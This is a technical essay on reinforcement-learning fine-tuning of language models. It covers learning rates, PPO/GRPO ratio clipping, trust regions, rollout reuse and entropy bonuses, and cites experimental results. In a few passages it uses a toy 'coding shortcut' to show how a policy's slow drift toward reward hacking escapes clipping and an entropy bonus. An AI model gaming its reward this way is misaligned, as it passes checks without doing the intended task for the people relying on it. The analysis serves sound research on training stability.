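A learning rate that is too low can leave the policy almost where it started. *Closing the Loop* (2026) trained looped language models, which pass their input through the same layers several times. At a rate of 1×10⁻⁶, none of four runs moved noticeably away from the reference model, with the KL divergence still around 0.0002 after 94 to 421 updates. In a successful run on grade-school mathematics, the divergence rose from 0.013 to 0.084. Yet Li and colleagues reached their target in 120 updates at the same rate of 1×10⁻⁶. A learning rate that works for one model may do almost nothing for another, because the same step in the weights can change some policies much more than others.

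High entropy can also be a sign that a run has not moved the model far enough. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, the run with a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁶ reached 45.4% accuracy after 80 updates and was still improving. Its entropy was 0.516 per token, compared with 0.143 at 1×10⁻⁵, the rate with the best final accuracy.

PPO shows a similar pattern. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, compared learning rates on a 1.5-billion-parameter model over 520 steps. Entropy fell faster and accuracy rose sooner at the higher rate than at 1×10⁻⁶, but accuracy also fluctuated more.

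Chen and colleagues examined the first 500 updates of PPO training on human preferences at three learning rates. Entropy stayed within a narrow band at 5×10⁻⁶, fluctuated more at 8×10⁻⁶ and much more at 1×10⁻⁵, but didn't collapse at any of them. KL divergence stayed comparatively low when the method gave the whole response one score, and grew faster when it split the score among individual tokens, especially at the higher rates. In one illustrative run at 1×10⁻⁵, two methods that split the score kept moving away from the reference model while their reward fell below zero, because they were taking large steps in a noisy direction.

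When Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate from 1×10⁻⁶ to 1×10⁻⁵, training became less stable and accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell by roughly 30%. The weights still moved along nearly straight lines, so a steady direction doesn't guarantee that the policy is improving.

Smaller differences in the learning rate don't always make one setting clearly better. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) compared 5×10⁻⁶ with 1×10⁻⁵ for GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. In scores averaged over roughly updates 650 to 1,000, the lower rate gave better results on a set of 500 mathematics problems and on the share of AIME problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. The higher rate gave better average accuracy per attempt on the AIME.

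### Recent recipes

Published research setups use learning rates that differ by more than a factor of ten, and their run lengths differ even more. The last column of the table gives the sum of the learning rates over all steps. With Adam, this sum is roughly the farthest a weight could move if every update pushed it in the same direction.

| Source | Method | Learning rate | Steps | Sum of learning rates |
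|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GRPO, 30 billion parameters | 1×10⁻⁶ | 120 | 0.00012 |
| *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* | GRPO, about 1 billion | 1×10⁻⁵ | 80 | 0.0008 |
| *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* | GRPO, 1.7 billion | 5×10⁻⁶ | about 1,000 | 0.005 |
| Chen and colleagues | PPO, 9 billion, with LoRA | 3×10⁻⁶ | about 6,000 | 0.018 |

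The last row is not directly comparable with the others because LoRA trains small added matrices instead of the model's own weights, and because one PPO step can include several updates on the same batch.

Other runs fall within the same range of lengths. Wei and colleagues trained for 500 steps, by which point accuracy had leveled off. Swapnil and colleagues trained for 400 steps with 2,048 rollouts per step. That is about 819,000 rollouts in total, nearly seven times as many as in Li and colleagues' run with 128 prompts per batch. Lian reports that DeepSeekMath, which introduced GRPO, trained its 7-billion-parameter model with a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁶ and groups of 64 rollouts.

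When the learning rate changes during a run, the number of steps is a weaker guide to how far the policy can move. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses a cosine schedule that lowers the learning rate from 5×10⁻⁷ to 5×10⁻⁸ over 300 steps, but stops training at step 200. This skips a third of the steps but only about 11% of the summed learning rate, because the rate is lowest at the end of the schedule.

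Lowering the learning rate also reduces noise more than progress. If the rate is cut to a tenth, the policy moves a tenth as fast in a steady direction, but the noise in each update adds only a hundredth as much divergence. This helps most late in training, when the policy has already made most of its gains and a larger share of each update is noise.

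## What does ratio clipping limit?

Ratio clipping limits how far repeated updates on one batch of rollouts can push a sampled token's probability. Once the probability has moved a set amount, usually 20%, in the direction given by the sign of the token's advantage, the token stops contributing a gradient. The limit resets with each batch, so it does little to restrict how far the policy moves over a whole run.

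### The objective, case by case

For one token, let r be its importance ratio, A its advantage and ε the clipping limit. PPO maximizes the average over tokens of

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where clip replaces r with the nearest end of the interval if r lies outside it. GRPO uses the same expression with its own advantages.

If A is positive, training pushes r up. Once r exceeds 1 + ε, the clipped term stays at (1 + ε) × A while r × A keeps growing, so the minimum is the constant clipped term, which has no gradient. If A is negative, training pushes r down, and the gradient is zero once r falls below 1 − ε.

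Everywhere else the minimum is r × A. Since ∇r = r × ∇ log p, the gradient of r × A is A × r × ∇ log p. The cases below use ε = 0.2.

| | r below 0.8 | r from 0.8 to 1.2 | r above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | A × r × ∇ log p | A × r × ∇ log p | 0 |
| Negative advantage | 0 | A × r × ∇ log p | A × r × ∇ log p |

Clipping does not remove the gradient outside the interval when the update would move the token's probability back toward its value at sampling. If a token with a negative advantage has become 30 times as likely since sampling, the ratio multiplies its gradient by 30, and clipping does not limit it. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Reusing*, identify these unclipped gradients as a cause of instability when a run reuses its rollouts, because rare tokens can reach very high ratios.

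The ratio therefore scales the gradient and determines when clipping sets it to zero. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, tested these two effects separately. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on Countdown, a task of combining given numbers to reach a target, and made two updates per batch. Stability barely changed when they fixed the scaling factor at 1 and kept the clipping, but training became unstable within 300 steps when they kept the scaling factor and removed the clipping.

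### A limit that restarts with every batch

Clipping removes a token's gradient, but it doesn't stop the token's probability from changing. At the first update on a batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping can't reduce that update, however high the learning rate. A later update can take a token's ratio from 1.19 to well past the clipping limit of 1.2. Because all tokens share the same weights, the gradients of other tokens can also keep changing a clipped token's probability.

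Adam's momentum keeps a weight moving after clipping sets its gradient to zero. If the gradient had been steady, Adam's running average of it shrinks by only 10% per update, so the weight still moves by a total of about nine full steps.

Even if clipping bounded the ratio exactly, the policy could still change completely over a run, because each batch's ratios are relative to the policy that generated it. With a ratio limit of 1.2, a token that starts at a probability of 1% can reach 1.2% in the first batch, 1.44% in the second and about 55% in the 22nd. Many runs last for hundreds of batches.

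Clipping can restrain abrupt changes, but a slow drift toward reward hacking may never trigger it. In the earlier example, each update raised the log-odds of the coding shortcut by 0.01. If a single token determines whether the policy takes the shortcut, four updates per batch raise that token's probability by at most 4%, far below the 20% limit. The shortcut's probability still reaches 50% after 115 batches.

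### Rare and common tokens

Clipping limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so the change it allows is proportional to the old probability. The table shows how far a token's probability can move within one batch before clipping removes its gradient. DAPO, a GRPO variant, keeps the lower limit of 0.8 but raises the upper one to 1.28.

| Probability when sampled | Upper limit of 1.2 | Upper limit of 1.28 | Lower limit of 0.8 |
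|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.012% | 0.0128% | 0.008% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 1.28% | 0.8% |
| 8% | 9.6% | 10.2% | 6.4% |
| 50% | 60% | 64% | 40% |
| 90% | No limit | No limit | 72% |
| 99% | No limit | No limit | 79% |

The upper limit has no effect on tokens whose probability is already above 83%, or above 78% with DAPO's setting, because their probability would reach 100% before the ratio reached the limit. The same ratio can also change the policy by very different amounts. Raising a token's probability from 50% to 60% produces a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats, roughly a hundred times as much as raising it from 1% to 1.2%.

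DAPO's wider limit lets the probability of rare tokens with a positive advantage rise faster, which could help the policy learn unusual but successful reasoning steps. But the gain per batch is small. A token with a probability of 1% needs 16 batches to reach 50% when the upper limit is 1.28, compared with 22 when it is 1.2.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *BandPO* that a much wider fixed limit would also cause a problem, because common tokens could never reach it. Letting a token at 8% gain 40 percentage points in one batch would require an ε of about 5. They instead set one bound on the divergence and use it to calculate a separate interval for each probability, which gives rare tokens more room.

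*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the upper limit on the ratio according to the advantage. On hard prompts, the few correct rollouts have large advantages, so their ratios grow fastest. In the token-level version, with groups of eight rollouts, the limit is 1.28 when one rollout is correct and falls to 1.2 when all are. The main version uses one ratio for the whole response. With a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, this version scored 44.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 41.3% for the same method with fixed limits.

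### A noisy estimate of a trust region

A batch of rollouts gives reliable information only about policies close to the one that generated it. PPO's predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), therefore directly limited the average KL divergence between the old and new policies, keeping the new policy within a "trust region" around the old one. Enforcing this limit takes a lot of computation for large models, so PPO introduced clipping as a substitute that requires less.

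Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it is a poor substitute when there are many possible tokens. They compare it with total variation, another measure of the distance between two distributions. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, which equals

½ × average of |r − 1| over tokens sampled from the old policy

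PPO checks |r − 1| for one sampled token, which amounts to estimating this average from a single draw.

Suppose the most likely token falls from 99% to 80% and the only alternative rises from 1% to 20%, so the total variation is 0.19. Half of |r − 1| for a sampled token is an estimate of that total variation. The old policy samples the common token 99% of the time, when the ratio is 0.81 and the estimate is about 0.1, and the rare token 1% of the time, when the ratio is 20 and the estimate is 9.5. The weighted average is 0.19, but neither estimate is close to it. Clipping would allow the common token's large drop, because 0.81 is still inside the usual interval. A token that rises from 0.01% to 1% has a ratio of 100 and loses its gradient, although its probability moves by less than one percentage point.

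Qi and colleagues replace the ratio test with an estimate of the divergence, which in its simplest form is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. The method removes the gradient only if the estimate exceeds a threshold and the update would move the token's probability further from its old value. In five large experiments, mostly with a 30-billion-parameter model, the method learned faster and more stably than GRPO with DAPO's clipping limits.

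They also investigated which updates cause training to collapse. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Without any trust region, training collapsed even at a very low learning rate. They could prevent this by blocking only the updates on tokens that had a negative advantage and whose probability had already fallen by at least 50 percentage points. These made up at most 0.5% of updates. A threshold of 80 points was too loose. Ordinary clipping would have blocked these updates too, since a fall of 50 points always takes the ratio to 0.5 or below, but it would also have blocked many harmless changes to rare tokens.

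### One update per batch

If a run makes only one update per batch, the current policy and the sampling policy are the same when the optimizer computes the gradient. Every ratio is exactly 1, so the gradient is the plain policy gradient, A × ∇ log p, and the clipping limit has no effect on the step size.

In practice, many systems generate rollouts with one program and train with another, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities from the same weights. At the first update, the ratio is exactly 1 only if the training program recomputes the old probabilities. If it uses those recorded during sampling, some ratios already differ from 1, especially for rare tokens. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, their method was stable when it measured change from the recorded probabilities but collapsed when it used recomputed ones.

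Two studies from 2026 reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether one update per batch is safe. Zhang and colleagues found that GRPO with one update per batch improved at first but collapsed within 800 steps, while the policy moved far from the reference model. With two updates per batch, clipping could take effect and training stayed stable. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with one update per batch also deteriorated sharply late in training.

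In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 of their own runs on mathematics with PPO and related methods. Of the 29 runs with several updates per batch, 23 failed, compared with 8 of the 45 runs with one update.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | GRPO, dividing by each group's standard deviation | PPO with a second network to predict rewards, normalizing over the batch |
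| Model and main task | 3 billion parameters, Countdown | 4 billion parameters, mathematics |
| Rollouts per batch | 1,024 | 256 to 1,024 |
| Run length | 800 steps with one update per batch | At least 60 steps, about 300 to 380 in the main runs |
| Sign of failure | Reward collapses | Entropy falls below 35% or rises above 180% of its starting value |
| One update per batch | Collapsed | 8 of 45 failed, none of the 25 with 1,024 rollouts |
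| Several updates per batch | Stable with 2, 8 and 16 updates | 23 of 29 failed |

Batch size explains part of Li and colleagues' results. All eight failures with one update used 256 or 512 rollouts per batch, as well as rewards that the final method dropped. But Zhang and colleagues' run collapsed with 1,024 rollouts, so batch size can't explain that failure.

Run length could matter more, because a run that looks stable after 300 steps might collapse by step 800. However, a policy that Li and colleagues trained for 800 steps before their main experiments did not collapse, which is some evidence against this explanation. They made one update per batch, using 512 rollouts for the first 500 steps and 1,024 after that.

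The most plausible remaining difference is how the two methods normalize advantages. GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation enlarges the advantages in nearly unanimous groups, which become more common as the policy masters a task. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, supports this. With two updates per batch, removing clipping did no harm within 300 steps, and the final reward was 0.73 without clipping and 0.74 with it. They attribute this to smaller updates for individual rollouts. AdamW cancels most of the effect of scaling all advantages by a constant, so the lower weight of nearly unanimous groups probably matters more than the overall size of the advantages. They didn't test Dr. GRPO in longer runs or with one update per batch.

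Results for several updates per batch also differ, partly because the studies define failure differently. In Zhang and colleagues' run with 16 updates per batch, entropy rose to 2.21, compared with 0.80 for their proposed method. They called the run stable because its reward held up, but it might have failed Li and colleagues' entropy test.

Dividing a batch among several updates also makes each update noisier. Twelve of Li and colleagues' 15 runs with eight updates per batch of 256 rollouts failed. If those runs used each rollout once, each update averaged over only 32 rollouts, compared with 512 in Zhang and colleagues' main runs. The two sets of runs also differed in starting model, maximum response length, reward and upper clipping limit. The upper limit alone doesn't explain the failures, since all eight runs that combined several updates with the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2 failed.

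A weak KL penalty was no substitute for clipping. With a coefficient of 0.001, Zhang and colleagues' single-update run still collapsed, at around step 900. They prevented the collapse by discarding rollouts that the policy already considered very likely, those whose tokens had an average probability (a geometric mean) above about 86%. They base this on a formula for the smallest divergence that results from changing a token's probability p by a small amount δ:

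KL ≈ δ² / (2p(1 − p))

The same change in probability therefore produces about 25 times as much divergence at 99% as at 50%.

Discarding the same share of rollouts at random led to collapse within 100 steps. Discarding only the likely rollouts with positive advantages also failed. Penalizing responses that the policy is confident about therefore seems to be a large part of the problem, which agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding. A wrong answer can contain many correct steps, and a negative advantage makes all of them less likely.

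### Reusing old rollouts

To reduce the work of generating text, engineers can split a large batch of rollouts into parts and train on each part once, or train on the same rollouts several times. In both cases, the later updates use stale rollouts, which were generated by the policy before it changed.

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, took the first approach to an extreme by dividing each batch into 1,024 updates instead of the usual four. All runs made 4,096 updates, so these runs collected only four batches. With the standard limits, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.8% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 47.3% for GRPO with four updates per batch.

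When a run makes 4,096 updates on only four batches, clipping limits the whole run because the limit resets only three times. If the limit of 1.2 held exactly, a token with a probability of 1% could rise to at most 2.1% over the four batches. With four updates per batch, the same number of updates would cover 1,024 batches, and the token could rise in each of them.

Widening the interval to between 0 and 5 restored fast early learning, but the run later collapsed. Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to responses with a negative advantage in which some token had become less than a ten-thousandth as likely as when it was sampled. Removing the gradients of the other tokens after such a token helped, but removing the gradient of the token itself didn't.

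Suppose the fifth token of a response now has a ratio of 0.0001, so the current policy would almost never reach the text that follows. An exact correction would also multiply the gradients of all later tokens by 0.0001, but GRPO uses only each token's own ratio. If a later token's ratio is 1, its gradient is 10,000 times too large. Clipping doesn't reduce it, because a ratio of 1 is within the clipping range.

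Tian and colleagues therefore drop the whole response once a token with a negative advantage falls that far. With the wide interval and this filter, average accuracy was 48.0%, and training took 18.1 hours instead of 23.7. The method matched or beat ordinary GRPO on four of five models. On the fifth, which has 8 billion parameters, it scored 48.2% against GRPO's 50.3%. Fresh rollouts were still useful. When all 4,096 updates to the first model used a single batch, its accuracy fell to 45.7%.

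Miao and colleagues reused each batch of rollouts for up to four updates. Compared with using each batch once, a fixed number of repeats made learning faster at first, but performance then fell sharply. The share of clipped tokens, the KL divergence from the sampling policy and the overall size of the gradient gave no clear warning of this drop. But the gradient of the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into token scores, jumped when performance began to fall.

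Their method discards an update when this gradient jumps and collects a new batch. It reached the final performance of single-use training with 2 to 2.9 times fewer rollouts on mathematics and three agent tasks. Their single-use GRPO runs improved steadily, so the collapse that Zhang and colleagues observed doesn't happen in every setup.

### Clipping and entropy

Clipping also changes how varied the policy's responses are, even when the reward contains no information. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, using rewards decided by a coin flip. Without clipping, positive and negative advantages cancel on average, so training doesn't push the policy in any consistent direction.

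Suppose random fluctuations have raised a token's probability from 1% to 1.3%, so that its ratio is 1.3. Half of its samples have an advantage of +1 and half have an advantage of −1. The upper limit removes the gradient of the positive half, while the negative half keeps its full weight of 1.3, so training lowers the token's probability on average. If the probability has instead fallen to 0.7%, the lower limit removes the gradient of the negative half, and training raises the probability.

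The effect on entropy depends on which tokens reach the limits. These are mostly rare ones. Pushing a rare token down makes the policy more predictable, so the upper limit lowers entropy. Pushing it up makes the policy less predictable, so the lower limit raises entropy. For one simplified algorithm, Park and colleagues prove that the change in entropy from a small update is proportional to

P(low) × (S(low) − H) − P(high) × (S(high) − H)

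P(low) and P(high) are the probabilities that a token is beyond the lower or upper limit, S is the average of −log p for those tokens, and H is the current entropy. The result holds only if both brackets are positive, meaning that clipped tokens are rarer than average. This isn't always true, but it was true throughout training for the two small models measured.

With clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the upper limit had more influence, and entropy fell under random rewards for Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. One reason for the upper limit's greater influence may be that the remaining gradient is proportional to the ratio, so it is larger above 1.2 than below 0.8.

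Real rewards also lower entropy, because they make successful responses more likely. On grade-school mathematics, Park and colleagues kept entropy roughly steady by removing the upper limit and raising the lower one from 0.8 to 0.85. Average accuracy was about the same as with standard clipping. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts declined with standard clipping but not with the changed limits.

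These results suggest why DAPO's higher upper limit slows the loss of entropy. They also fit an experiment in which Qi and colleagues removed the limits for tokens with probabilities below 10%. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but hardly sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit made early learning much faster, but entropy then collapsed and the reward fell. Removing both limits made training fast and stable.

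## Does an entropy bonus weaken optimization?

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading out its probabilities, so in theory it stops the policy from always giving a highest-scoring response. At the coefficients researchers usually try, between about 0.001 and 0.01, it mostly affects tokens that make little difference to the reward and hardly restrains the choices that decide it. Too large a coefficient turns the output into noise.

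### The best policy under an entropy bonus

Training with the bonus tries to maximize

J(p) = average of r(y) under p + α × H(p)

where H(p) is the policy's entropy and α is the coefficient. With N possible responses, H(p) equals log N minus the KL divergence from the uniform distribution, so an entropy bonus is a KL penalty whose reference model picks responses completely at random. Replacing β with α and q(y) with 1/N in the best policy under a KL penalty gives

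p\*(y) = exp(r(y) / α) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two responses with equal rewards end up equally likely under the bonus, even if the policy originally preferred one of them a million to one. A KL penalty would preserve that preference.

The table shows how often the best policy picks the only option that earns a point when all others earn zero.

| Coefficient | Entropy bonus, 4 options | Entropy bonus, 150,000 options | KL penalty, option starts at 1% |
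|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 0.002% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 13% | 99.6% |
| 0.05 | Above 99.99% | 99.97% | Above 99.99% |

An entropy bonus gives every useless option some probability, so its effect depends on the number of options. A game may have four moves, but a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 or more.

### The bonus under normalized advantages

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, write the update for one token, leaving out clipping, as

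A × ∇ log p(token) + α × ∇H

In GRPO, A is the normalized advantage, so halving every reward leaves A unchanged and doesn't make the entropy bonus relatively stronger. Without division by the standard deviation, halving the rewards has the same effect on the balance between reward and bonus as doubling α. The reward scale also matters if the entropy is added to the reward before normalization, in which case the bonus behaves like a small length penalty.

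Normalization also limits how much the bonus can restrain a policy that is close to certain. Suppose a single token decides whether the policy takes the coding shortcut, only the shortcut earns the reward, and groups have eight rollouts. Once the shortcut's probability p is close to 1, all eight rollouts take it in most groups, so the reward produces no update. The occasional group with one failure gives that rollout an advantage of −2.65. Averaged over all groups, the reward pushes the log-odds up by about 2.65 × (1 − p), while the bonus pushes them down by about α × (1 − p) × log-odds. The two balance when the log-odds reach 2.65/α.

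With α = 0.01, that gives log-odds of 265, while an unnormalized reward of one point would give 100. Both values mean the choice is practically certain, so an entropy bonus of this size would not stop a policy from taking a rewarded shortcut every time.

### Why entropy falls during training

Without a bonus, entropy usually falls quickly. For a small change in the policy,

change in H = −Cov(log p, change in log p)

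where the covariance is an average over the policy's own tokens. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) derives this by differentiating −Σ p log p. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to zero, and only the terms with log p remain. Entropy falls if the tokens that gain probability are mostly those that were already likely.

If an update changes each token's log-probability by a step size η times its advantage A, the formula becomes

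change in H ≈ −η × Cov(log p, A)

Suppose the policy chooses among three tokens and exactly one of them leads to a reward of 1. The advantages below are the rewards minus their mean.

| Token | Probability | log p | Advantage if the first token is right | Advantage if the third is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | −0.36 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Second | 20% | −1.61 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Third | 10% | −2.30 | −0.7 | +0.9 |
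| Covariance | | | +0.31 | −0.15 |

Entropy starts at 0.80 nats. With η = 0.1, it falls by about 0.03 nats if the most likely token is correct and rises by about 0.015 nats if the least likely token is correct.

The first case is more common because pretrained models already tend to give good tokens higher probability. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, which explains the steady fall in entropy.

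However, the formula with the advantage depends on the optimizer. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance matched the observed changes in entropy, but Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found only weak correlations. They suggest this is because the theory assumes plain SGD, while they trained with AdamW. The first formula doesn't depend on the optimizer because it uses the actual change in log-probability, and replacing that change with the advantage is the uncertain step.

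Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, derive a more detailed estimate for each token position. A token's contribution to the change in entropy is proportional to

−A × p × (1 − p) × (log p + H)

The last bracket changes sign at p = e^(−H). Reinforcing a token lowers entropy if the token's probability is above this threshold and raises entropy if it is below. Penalizing a token does the opposite. In the three-token example, the threshold is 45%. On three models, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.72 with the measured changes, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for the simple covariance.

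High-probability tokens make up most of any response, so rewarding correct responses mainly reinforces tokens above the threshold. Jin and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Entropy ended at 0.018 nats per token with ordinary GRPO, at 0.015 when they trained only on tokens with non-negative advantages, and at 0.88 when they trained only on tokens with non-positive advantages.

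### Why a plain bonus often fails

A fixed bonus has worked well in games and robotics, but in language models the range of useful coefficients is narrow. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each of two coefficients. Entropy stayed under control at 0.001, but at 0.005 it exploded by step 40, the distribution over the first token became nearly uniform, and the model wrote mostly meaningless text. Jin and colleagues found an even narrower range for this model. A coefficient of 0.001 slowed the fall in entropy, but 0.002 made entropy rise continuously late in training.

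A policy can easily raise its entropy bonus by spreading a little probability over many useless tokens. Moving 1% of the probability from a near-certain token to a single alternative adds about 0.06 nats of entropy, while spreading the same 1% evenly over 100,000 tokens adds 0.17 nats. But a policy that did this at every step would have a 0.004% chance of writing 1,000 tokens without a useless one.

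To see when this happens, suppose that N useless tokens share a total probability u at some position, and that picking one lowers the expected advantage by g. Raising the raw scores of all these tokens together increases entropy at a rate of u × (log(N/u) − H) and lowers the average advantage at a rate of u × (1 − u) × g. Training therefore makes the useless tokens more likely if

α × (log(N/u) − H) > (1 − u) × g

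With N = 100,000, u = 1% and H = 0.5, the bonus prevails only if g is below about 0.016 at α = 0.001, or below about 0.08 at α = 0.005. A reasoning model can often recover from one odd token, so the true value of g could plausibly lie between these two thresholds.

Both rates are proportional to u, so the useless tokens spread slowly at first and then faster. Jiang and colleagues suggest that uncertainty also spreads along the response, because an odd token makes the next ones harder to predict. Once the text is incoherent, every rollout in a group fails, so their advantages are all zero and the reward no longer counteracts the bonus.

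Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, gives a bound on how far a policy trained with the bonus can fall short of the best reward. One of its terms is

α × (T × log V − log M)

where T is the response length, V the vocabulary size and M the number of optimal responses. Shen's main experiment used a coefficient of 0.002 and responses of up to 3,072 tokens. With a vocabulary of 150,000 and ten suitable tokens at each position, the term is about 59, although a correct answer earns only one point. An upper bound this large doesn't prove that the bonus does harm, but it gives no guarantee that the policy will be any good.

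Shen also ran an artificial test with 100,000 possible actions. The plain bonus improved performance when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when only one or five were.

### Clamped and adaptive bonuses

Shen uses a clamped entropy to avoid rewarding useless tokens. It is computed by keeping only the more likely tokens at each position, rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1, and taking the entropy of the result. In the artificial test, this version helped even with five or fewer optimal actions.

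In the main experiment, the method left out the least likely third of the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that lowers the maximum entropy only from 11.9 to 11.5 nats, so we would expect little benefit from the lower maximum alone.

The method also adjusts the coefficient, which starts at 0.002, rises when the clamped entropy is below 0.15, and falls when it is above 0.24. Each adjustment is 0.002 times the distance from the target range, so if the shortfall stays at 0.1 nats, the coefficient would take about ten adjustments to rise from 0.002 to 0.004. To prevent overshooting, the method keeps the coefficient between 0.0006 and 0.009.

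Jiang and colleagues restrict the bonus more tightly. They calculate entropy over only the most likely tokens that together reach a set share of the probability, and they apply the bonus only at the positions where this entropy is highest. These positions often hold words that set the direction of the reasoning, such as "then". They penalize the squared distance between the entropy and its value at the start of training, rather than maximizing entropy, so the penalty also pushes entropy down if it rises above that value.

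The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for Shen and five for Jiang and colleagues. The baseline is GRPO for Shen and Dr. GRPO for Jiang and colleagues.

| Study and model | No bonus | Fixed plain bonus | Modified bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen, 1.5-billion-parameter base model | 45.0% | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| Shen, 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model | 61.6% | 62.5% | 64.4% |
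| Jiang and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter model | 44.2% | 44.5% | 46.1% |

The plain bonus added less than a percentage point in each case, and the modified versions added about two or three points. Shen reports the checkpoint with the best average test score for each method, so all his figures are probably somewhat too high. Jiang and colleagues' method gained more when they took the most common answer from several attempts, scoring 54.6%, compared with 48.7% for Dr. GRPO and 49.2% for the plain bonus.

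In a separate test, Shen kept the clamping but fixed the coefficient instead of adjusting it. Accuracy was similar, but entropy exploded midway through training and the responses grew longer, with repeated reasoning.

### Does higher entropy raise the final accuracy?

Cui and colleagues fitted the relationship between accuracy R and entropy H as

R = −a × e^H + b

with positive constants a and b for each setup. According to this formula, a model gains accuracy by using up its entropy, and accuracy can never exceed b − a, its value when the entropy reaches zero. If the formula described a causal limit, slowing the loss of entropy would leave more room for improvement.

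Jia and colleagues tested whether raising entropy early in training is enough to improve the final result. They trained Qwen3-8B in three runs that differed only in the first 500 steps. One used ordinary GRPO, one added 0.01 times the entropy to the training objective, and one added 0.01 times the entropy to the reward. All three then continued with ordinary GRPO for another 500 steps. Both bonuses raised entropy while active, but all three runs ended at the same accuracy plateau. Just after the switch, the two bonus runs were slightly behind the baseline.

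This is good evidence that high entropy early on did not lead the policy to a better solution that lasted. It is weaker evidence about a bonus that stays on. Removing the bonus restores the original objective and its best policy, so theory would suggest a return to the baseline. The experiment also covers only one model and one coefficient, and both bonuses rewarded entropy without selecting particular tokens.

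The methods that beat their baselines controlled entropy throughout training and were selective about where they did so. Cui and colleagues proposed two methods that act only on the small share of tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov removes the gradients of some of these tokens, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. The verl training library's documentation, verl's *Recipe* (2025), reports average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.6% with GRPO, 40.4% with Clip-Cov and 40.6% with KL-Cov. A 32-billion-parameter model averaged 45.8%, 50.3% and 52.2%, respectively.

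Later comparisons were less favorable to KL-Cov and Clip-Cov. On Qwen3-8B, Jia and colleagues measured 61.9% for DAPO, 61.1% for KL-Cov and 58.0% for Clip-Cov. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, KL-Cov was slightly better than DAPO and Clip-Cov slightly worse. The stronger baseline, DAPO, may explain part of the difference from earlier results, since KL-Cov still beat plain GRPO on both models.

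Jin and colleagues compared several methods on the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with four updates per batch. The adaptive bonus in the table is active only when entropy is below its level before training, and its coefficient rises while entropy stays below that level. The entropy term inside the advantage is Cheng and colleagues' method, which gives tokens at uncertain positions a larger advantage but doesn't directly reward uncertainty.

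| Method | Final entropy (nats) | Mathematics, per attempt | Mathematics, solved at least once in 64 attempts | Programming, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 12.4% |
| Adaptive bonus | 0.31 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 6.3% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.21 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 7.9% |
| KL-Cov | 0.20 | 43.5% | 74.4% | 7.6% |
| Entropy term inside the advantage | 0.017 | 45.5% | 71.0% | 11.8% |

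Final entropy differed between runs by a factor of almost 20, but accuracy per attempt in mathematics varied by only two percentage points. In the adaptive run, accuracy kept rising while entropy stayed near its starting level, so a model can gain accuracy without giving up entropy. Higher entropy was associated with a larger share of problems solved at least once, as expected from more varied responses, but also with lower accuracy in programming, which was not in the training data.

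The choice of tokens may matter less than Cui and colleagues' theory implies. Jin and colleagues removed gradients from the same share of tokens as Clip-Cov, but chose those tokens at random from the ones with positive advantages. Accuracy per attempt in mathematics was 44.9%, almost the same as with Clip-Cov, although entropy fell to 0.058.

Accuracy can also improve while entropy falls. When Jia and colleagues added reward budgeting to existing methods, entropy generally decreased and accuracy rose in nearly every comparison. They also note that entropy and accuracy are closely linked mainly in curves averaged over many runs, and that the curves for individual methods differ.

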